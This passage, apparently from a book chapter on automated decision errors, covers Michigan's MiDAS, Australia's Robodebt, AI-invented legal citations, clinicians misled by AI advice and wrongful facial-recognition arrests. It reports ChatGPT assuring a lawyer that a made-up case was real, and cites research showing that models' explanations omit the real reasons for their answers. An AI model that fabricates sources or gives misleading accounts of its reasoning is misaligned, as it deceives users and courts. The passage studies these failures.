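Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for some of the sub-postmasters, and a group of computer scientists and lawyers had proposed another approach. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, its audit reports and the way its makers handled faults and changes. It would have to prove the system's reliability only if those documents gave grounds for doubt. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on honest disclosure, and the Post Office already had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help a defendant. Its advantage is that defendants would no longer have to name a fault before seeing the records, and it would cost little where the records already exist. In Misra's case, the Post Office would have had to hand over a note that its lawyers had received three days before the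 trial.

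## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia, 2013 to 2026

Horizon's false shortfalls came from software faults, but much of the harm in two later government programs, in Michigan and Australia, came from rules that officials had chosen. Both programs compared benefit claims with wage records, treated a mismatch as a sign of wrongdoing, and left the claimant to prove otherwise. Government advisers in Australia had explained the method's flaws before the program there made its first decision.

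### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on new claims in October 2013. A state lawyer later disclosed in court that the agency had also used it to search for fraud in claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Until 7 August 2015, Government Technology reports, MiDAS operated without human backup. Claimants who sued the agency described the process like this:

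1. MiDAS compared a person's claim with what employers had reported.
2. If the two differed, it sent a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. It often sent this to an online account that she had stopped checking once she found work.
3. If she did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency demanded the overpaid benefit back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

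Someone the agency had overpaid by $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

Some false matches arose because people claim unemployment benefit by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. If a woman lost her job at the end of April and claimed from May, her employer would still report her April wages as a total for April to June. That total would not show that she earned all of it before she claimed.

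### Michigan checks its own decisions

In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed had been upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) called this a 92 per cent error rate, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate could have been far lower among findings that were not appealed. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time.

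The agency then re-examined cases in which nobody had appealed. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 findings and rejected 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for a review of the others, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final result the following August:

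| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

Appeals had settled only 4,955 further cases, about 7 per cent of the total. The accusations involved 49,910 people, and the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

This review was close to the full audit that Lederberg's rule requires, because it covered people who had never complained. The agency was judging its own decisions, which gave it a reason to reverse too few of them, so the 85 per cent reversal rate probably doesn't overstate the errors.

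A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could detect a discrepancy in the records, but it had no good way to distinguish a lie from a mistake, and it treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud. An unanswered questionnaire is evidence of guilt only if innocent people are more likely than guilty people to answer it, and innocent people who never saw theirs could not answer.

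The second row is the most useful evidence about human review. Findings that had also gone to an investigator were reversed less often, but the agency still reversed 44 per cent of them. The investigators may have deferred to the computer, as people did in the experiments on automation bias, or they may have been applying the same bad test of fraud. The comparison also can't show how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not choose at random which cases they saw.

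### Repair before recognition in Michigan

The agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases in August 2015, after claimants began suing, but it did not publish the extent of the errors until sixteen months later. An agreement in February 2017 made the new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state was still dropping criminal charges in July 2017.

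Compensation beyond refunds took longer. The lawyer Jennifer Lord sued for damages in 2015, and the parties argued for years about whether the claimants had sued in time and whether they could claim damages from the state. The state settled in 2022. Bridge Michigan reports that in November of that year the agency awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### Income averaging

Australia's program, which became known as Robodebt, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It looked for people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. The tax office had records of each person's annual earnings, but the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. The program divided the annual figure evenly among the 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

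Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$20,800 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$520 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income over A$100. Her averaged income is

$$\frac{20{,}800}{26} = 800 \text{ dollars a fortnight,}$$

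so the program infers that she hid A$800 in every fortnight on benefit. It calculates her debt as

$$13 \times 0.6 \times (800-100) = 5{,}460 \text{ dollars.}$$

She owes nothing, and the government asks her to repay about four-fifths of the A$6,760 she received.

Now suppose another woman has the same job for the same 13 fortnights, but she claims benefit while she is working and hides her wages.

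| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Real income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,600 |
| Averaged income | A$800 | A$800 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$6,760 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,460 | A$5,460 |

The program can't distinguish the two women, because averaging discards the dates when they earned the money. If it had the right dates for the job, it could spread the wages over that period alone, and the honest woman would have no debt. But people on benefits often have casual work, and their pay can change every fortnight even in the same job.

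### Who had to prove what

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort. An officer would usually contact the recipient and other sources, such as her employer, and average her income only if that failed. Under Robodebt, if the recipient did not explain the discrepancy when asked, the system averaged her income without an officer first looking for evidence elsewhere.

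"Last resort" had therefore come to mean that a recipient had not answered a letter satisfactorily. The government had the legal power to ask employers for the dates, but it left recipients to find them, sometimes for work done as far back as 2010. Like sub-postmasters facing Horizon's figures, they had to disprove a calculation with records they might not have. If they failed, the government could deduct the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

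Federal Court judge Beach (2026) stated in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Five years of warnings

The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed the program, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Human Services described its idea to Social Services in October 2014. Two Social Services officials who heard the idea recalled later that they had thought it laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but neither said so to Human Services.

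On 7 November a policy adviser at Social Services wrote that the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so an averaged debt could be wrong. He could not see how the government would defend such a debt in court. He also warned that the department could not let an averaged debt "reach a tribunal". On 18 December an in-house lawyer gave a shorter, more cautious opinion that averaging might not comply with the law.

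In a planning document from that December, based on 866,857 records, Human Services noted that averaging increased the debts by 13.06 per cent. The increase was a reason to check a sample of cases, though it didn't prove that the extra debt was false.

In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new law was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

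Press criticism grew at the end of 2016, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the program to improve it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated and reported in April that the program complied with the law. Human Services then resumed it. The Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

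Meanwhile, tribunals were rejecting averaged debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt, and repeated this in later cases. But decisions at his level bound the government only in the case being decided, and the tribunal did not publish them. Human Services could cancel one person's debt, decline to appeal and keep using the method on everyone else. An appeal might have produced a public ruling that applied to every debt.

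The prospect of such a ruling ended the program. In 2019, Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service. That September, the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging was unlawful, and in November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded her case.

| Stage | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Autumn 2013 or soon after | 2015 |
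| First credible warning | By 2015, when claimants sued | November 2014 |
| Recognition | December 2016 | November 2019 |
| Repair | August 2015 | November 2019 |
| Redress | Refunds from 2017; damages settled in 2022 | Refunds from 2020; some compensation not due until 2028 |
| General safeguard | None beyond the agency itself | New rules on legal advice by February 2026; no law on automated decisions by November 2026 |

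In Australia, unusually among these cases, the warning came before the error. Officials identified the program's wrong assumption in writing while it was still a proposal, and McCarthy thought wrong assumptions were the thing to criticise in a bad program. The faulty step was a division by 26, so this was not one of the programs that Weizenbaum said nobody understands.

### Trust in the computer or a wish for savings

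Officials may have trusted the program, or they may have wanted the money and used automation to collect it on a scale and with a confidence that the evidence did not support. Officials who simply trusted the program would probably describe its method openly and be surprised when someone showed that it was wrong, while officials who used it as an excuse would probably hide the method.

Australia's Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its officials that the program would not involve averaging. Officials were also under pressure to find savings. The budget package was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop". The Royal Commission into Robodebt,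 which reported in July 2023, found it remarkable how far public servants would go to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings", according to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

But most of the officials were probably not lying. The Anti-Corruption Commission accepted, as the Royal Commission had, that the two Human Services staff who developed the idea honestly saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new. Two Social Services officials first thought the law would have to change, then persuaded themselves that it would not. The Anti-Corruption Commission blamed a rushed timetable and the "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch that designed the program. The Australian Public Service Commission, which examined officials' conduct separately, thought some had relied too heavily on assumptions and become fixed on delivering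 the savings.

The senior officials put too much trust in a legal argument and their colleagues' assurances. There is little sign that they deferred to a computer, and a clerk working by hand could have made the same mistake. The computer mattered because it removed the officer who would have phoned the employer to check. Human Services' draft proposal said that the digital process would let it handle work beyond its capacity, and such checks were much of that work.

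The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. In passages that Beach quoted, the Royal Commission said that he knew in February that the plan needed a new law, was told in a March proposal that it did not, and "chose not to inquire". It concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The Anti-Corruption Commission answered that this was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget, and that ministers have to rely on their departments' assurances. It added that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the plan better. This is a fair point, but it also means that nobody in the process was responsible for noticing that the legal advice had been reversed.

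Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement in 2021, saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the program was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. He had not seen thousands of documents that the Royal Commission later made public. Beach, who approved the second settlement in 2026, thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known. Beach's view seems to fit the evidence best. Carelessness and haste can explain much of what happened in 2015, apart from Withnell's deceit, but they do not explain well why the program continued for nearly three years after its problems were well known.

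Much less is known about motives in Michigan. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, accused the state of "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest", in a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The penalties brought in money, so the state had a motive. But Blanchard was arguing his clients' case, and no inquiry with powers like the Royal Commission's has questioned the officials under oath. There is also no known equivalent of the Australian advice of 2014. According to the record, the agency let MiDAS accuse tens of thousands of people without checking a sample of its findings against the facts. Officials could have done this because they trusted the program or because they didn't care whether it was right.

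### Refunds and findings of corruption

In 2020 the Australian government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A class action was settled in 2021 for a further A$112 million. After the Royal Commission's documents came out, two claimants sought to reopen that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

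People who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who had not can take A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone who thinks these amounts are too low can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the false debt contributed to the death. Beach referred to many documented deaths connected with the program. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to run from October 2026 to March 2027 and the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

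The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including debts that the government cancelled but had never collected. The refunds, both settlements and their costs, which are the only parts where money changes hands, come to about A$1.4 billion. Since A$751 million of this was money the government had wrongly taken, it ends up more than A$600 million worse off, not counting the cost of running the program and the inquiries.

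Holding individuals accountable has taken even longer. The Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, saying in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and heard from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions.

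### Safeguards since then

The usual remedy is to put a person back into the decision. Michigan did so in 2015, and a later state audit gives some idea of the delay this may cause. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, by December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, most of them presumably left over from the pandemic, and had not paid the claims in nearly 80 per cent of them. Those claimants were still waiting for their benefits, though they had not been falsely penalised. The surge in claims would have strained any system, so the audit doesn't show that human review caused the delay.

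There is also evidence that human review often fails to catch errors. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty program look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Michigan's 44 per cent reversal rate fits his argument, although his evidence came largely from experiments and other kinds of decision.

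The Royal Commission recommended stricter rules on legal advice for budget proposals, and the Australian government had put them into effect by February 2026. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought that competent independent advice would very probably have stopped Robodebt in its original form. The rules would do less to stop a program that is lawful but inaccurate.

The Royal Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government finished consulting on a legal framework in January 2025, but as of November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a program had made a decision, explain the grounds and offer a review. Notice and review would have helped many people in both countries, provided the letters reached them.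 An explanation might have helped most with Robodebt, because someone who learned that the government had divided her annual pay by 26 could have seen the mistake at once.

In November, while the bill was still before parliament, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report, describes the group's main example, a program that sets how much home care an older person receives. The group says the program regularly underestimates what people need, and that the assessors who use it are not allowed to change a wrong result.

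## Machine-learned advice and language models, 2020 to 2026

Robodebt's mistake was in a rule that officials had written down, but a learned model has no written rules that someone could read to find an error.

### Advice without rules

Programmers build a learned model by giving a program many examples and letting it adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes an answer by doing this repeatedly. A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could call up the rule behind it and dispute it, but an engineer can print out every number in a language model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

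A chatbot will explain its answer if a user asks, but the explanation may not give the real reasons. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions, and the explanations they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. The way ELIZA's users reacted to it suggests the same, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it identified had directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias.

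Users also have trouble learning when to expect errors. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that newer language models answered more questions correctly than older ones but still failed some easy questions while solving much harder ones. Users therefore had to check the answers to even the easiest questions. The newer models also gave wrong answers to many questions that older models had avoided answering.

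One explanation is that developers reward guessing. Suppose a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from a guess, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a lawyer thinks a false citation does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, they would want an answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be correct.

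*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models decline to pick an answer when none of the options is right. Each question gave a passage from an American court opinion and asked which of several rulings the court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir removed the right ruling, so the correct choice was "none". Six ordinary language models picked a ruling in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. A program designed to report probabilities did so in 30 per cent, but it also declined to answer 26 per cent of the questions that had a right answer. Most of the models were small and cheap and had little time to reason, so the best models may do better.

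### *Mata v. Avianca*

Invented legal citations should be among the easiest errors to correct. A lawyer with a legal database can look up a case in a minute, the opposing side has a strong reason to check, and a judge can publicly punish anyone who cites an invented one.

The first famous example went much as McCarthy would have expected. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart injured his knee. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer that it was. When the judge ordered copies of the opinions, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written.

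On 22 June the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined them $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel also found that they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court, so he was punishing them for more than trusting a chatbot.

The correction took less than four months, and newspapers around the world reported it. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

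### The count since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented or distorted material from AI. The database leaves out false citations that no court noticed. Langham (2026) took the American totals from it in July 2026 for *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries involving lawyers.

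| Year | American cases, all filers | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by 27 July | 361 by 12 October |

Most of the others involve people representing themselves. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a world total of 2,334 as of 23 November 2026.

The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. But cases often reach the database late. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712. The latest total, minus the 2026 cases, is 944 for the same years, a third more. Cases from the third quarter of 2026 have had less time to be added than those from the first, so some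 of the 19 per cent fall between the two quarters may disappear. Courts also rule weeks or months after a lawyer files a brief, so these figures reflect somewhat earlier behaviour.

### Sanctions, and lawyers who did it again

Courts fined someone in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 and referred 59 to disciplinary bodies, according to Langham. In the 668 cases from the first seven months of 2026, they imposed 58 fines and made 21 referrals. The share of cases with a fine fell from 19 to 9 per cent, though some of the 2026 cases were still open. Vaquill puts the median payment in lawyers' cases at $3,000 and the largest at about $110,000.

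Some lawyers repeated the error after someone had caught it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or distorted quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

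National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases a New York lawyer cited in a trademark brief in June 2025 did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards the costs of the lawyer who had reported the problem.

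Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner at an Illinois firm of about 440 lawyers who used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, although she and some of her colleagues had published articles about the risks of unverified AI. She told the court that she had expected other partners to review her work, but the lead lawyer said he did not regard checking cases as part of his final review. A second reader was little help, as in Skitka's experiment with pairs of students. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

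Judges have also issued orders containing false citations. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial judge's order in a criminal case because it contained false citations, and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before the supreme court for six months. In October a federal appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose clerk had used AI to draft an order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people.

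### Growing use or persistent overtrust

The number of recorded cases is the product of four things:

$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times f \times u \times r$$

Here *N* is the number of filings that people draft with AI, and *f* is the share of those drafts with a false citation. The only variable that measures overtrust is *u*, the share of false citations that nobody catches before filing. Finally, *r* is the share of those uncaught citations that a court notices and writes about.

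*N* has certainly grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Nobody has a good figure for how many people representing themselves use it. *r* has probably grown too, since judges now know what to look for.

The best evidence on *f* comes from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, who gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early versions were false, compared with 1.23 per cent in the best version from mid-2024 and 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. But newer versions also cite more cases. Suppose an early brief had 5 citations and a recent one has 15, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one false citation is

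$$1-0.75^{5} \approx 0.76 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.9343^{15} \approx 0.64,$$

so a much better model would hardly have reduced the number of faulty drafts.

More use and closer scrutiny could therefore explain the whole rise, even if lawyers had become more careful. Testing this would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year. Michigan learned how often MiDAS had been wrong through this kind of full audit. Without such an audit of filings, the cases of people who repeated the mistake are better evidence of overtrust than the totals. They show that overtrust can persist after a direct warning, but not how often it does.

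The totals are also small compared with the courts' workload. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, counted about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he did not think there were that many.

Punishing lawyers does little to teach people who represent themselves. Each may be using a chatbot in court for the first time, and Liu and colleagues point out that many don't know it can invent cases. Self-represented litigants also lack lawyers' commercial databases, so an error that a lawyer could easily check may be hard for them to check. In Canada anyone can look up a judgment free on one website, but American records are scattered, and the official federal system charges by the page.

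If the recent fall is real, better models may explain it more than better habits. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that the problem was "not yet self-correcting", but Charlotin attributes most of the fall to improved AI. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a test that supports his explanation, though it was not peer reviewed. Anyone who stops checking citations because of this will be exposed to a subtler mistake. In 933 of the 2,203 matters Demir found in the database, someone had cited a real source for something it did not support. Finding that mistake requires reading the source as well as confirming that it exists.

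Courts are now writing general rules. California requires its courts to adopt policies on AI, and Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing must vouch that its citations, quotations and rulings are not fabricated. In 2023, lawyers already had a duty to check what they signed.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors are harder to study than lawyers because they can't look up the right diagnosis, so researchers plant errors in the advice they give them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI program. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

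| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the experts misread most of the mammograms on which the program was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The program was also imaginary, and radiologists would soon stop using a real one that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases.

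Language models have produced similar results. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the gap there was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

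Advice that is usually right can still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, alone and then with a language model that cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who had been right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 92 per cent of the time if they thought none of the model's sources supported that advice, but only 35 per cent of the time if they thought one did. Physicians who had been wrong at first accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time if they thought none did. The study did not assign the sources at random, and physicians who already found the advice convincing may have read its sources more generously.

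Harm was rare in a trial of a program that reads lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that in 12 of those, pathologists changed a correct answer to match its mistake. Those 12 were 0.2 per cent of all readings but 10 per cent of those in which the program was wrong. A low overall rate can therefore reflect a good program rather than careful users.

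Doctors also ignore good advice. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases, compared with 74 per cent for those without it and about 90 per cent for GPT-4 alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians in a single set of experiments sometimes followed wrong suggestions and sometimes rejected right ones.

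### Skill after the program is switched off

A 2025 study of colonoscopy suggested that the loss of skill Bainbridge had warned about can happen to experienced doctors within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced a program to highlight polyps on the screen. They compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

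The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. The centres' workload also rose from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, counting those done with the program, and busier doctors may find less.

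When doctors in the later period used the program, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Either their skill had fallen so far that the program could not make up for it, or something else had changed as well. The study is a good reason to measure skill before and after a hospital adopts such a program, but it is weak evidence of how much skill is lost and can't show whether the loss lasts.

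### Facial recognition in Detroit

In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home near Detroit, in front of his wife and young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. The evidence had begun with a blurred image from a security camera:

1. An examiner at the Michigan State Police used a program to compare the image with the state's collection of about 49 million photographs.
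2. The program produced a list of similar faces, on which Williams's old driving-licence photograph came ninth.
3. The examiner chose Williams and sent his name to Detroit. The report warned in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.
4. A detective put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not been in the shop.
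5. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to obtain a warrant.

The line-up looked like a second piece of evidence, but it depended on the first. If a program finds a false resemblance only once in a million comparisons, a search of 49 million photographs will still turn up

$$49{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 49$$

innocent people who look like the thief. A witness who then picks one of them has confirmed the resemblance, which the police already knew about, and not the identity. NORAD's officers had independent evidence to check. Detroit's detectives could have obtained some by asking where Williams had been on the day of the theft, but they did not ask before they arrested him.

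Detroit limited facial recognition to serious crimes in 2019, and in June 2020 its police chief, James Craig, said that the software would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time if used by itself. Police still made another mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after a facial recognition match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

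In June 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone on a facial-recognition match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. They must have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they show his photograph to a witness. The city also agreed to train officers and to review every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get a warrant. These rules, which came more than four years after the arrest, deal with the mistake that the warning on the report had only described.

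They also apply only to Detroit. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight known wrongful arrests in the United States after such matches, and found that 15 police departments had arrested people without independent evidence. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In July police arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been at home.

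### Deciding first, showing doubt and giving reasons

If people anchor on a program's answer, committing to their own first may help. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately got the advice with an explanation, but they still followed much of it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for companies that want to sell systems with those designs.

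Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022 and found that those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. A trial of doctors by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, compared the two orders. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 85 per cent, those who saw it second about 82, and those with ordinary reference sources 75. The AI was usually right in that trial, so deferring to it tended to raise scores, and the results are little evidence of which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

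Another remedy is for the program to express doubt. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, with answers from a fictional AI search engine. People agreed with the answers less, and got more questions right, when the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. The method fails when the model is confidently wrong, as the models in Demir's test often were. Demir found that accepting the best language model's answer only when a second program agreed roughly halved its wrong citations, but sent more questions to a person.

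Of the remedies for excessive trust, explanations have the poorest record. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent unaided and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the 2.2-point improvement could have been chance. Some of the images highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have exposed the bias.

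Lawyers can also have a program check their citations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to legal databases found 84 per cent of the false citations planted in excerpts from briefs, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. Only about one in four of Claude Opus 4.8's warnings were false, but it found just 63 per cent of the false citations. Half the excerpts contained an error, so in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false. A lawyer who gets mostly false warnings may learn to dismiss them, as the Therac-25's operators did.

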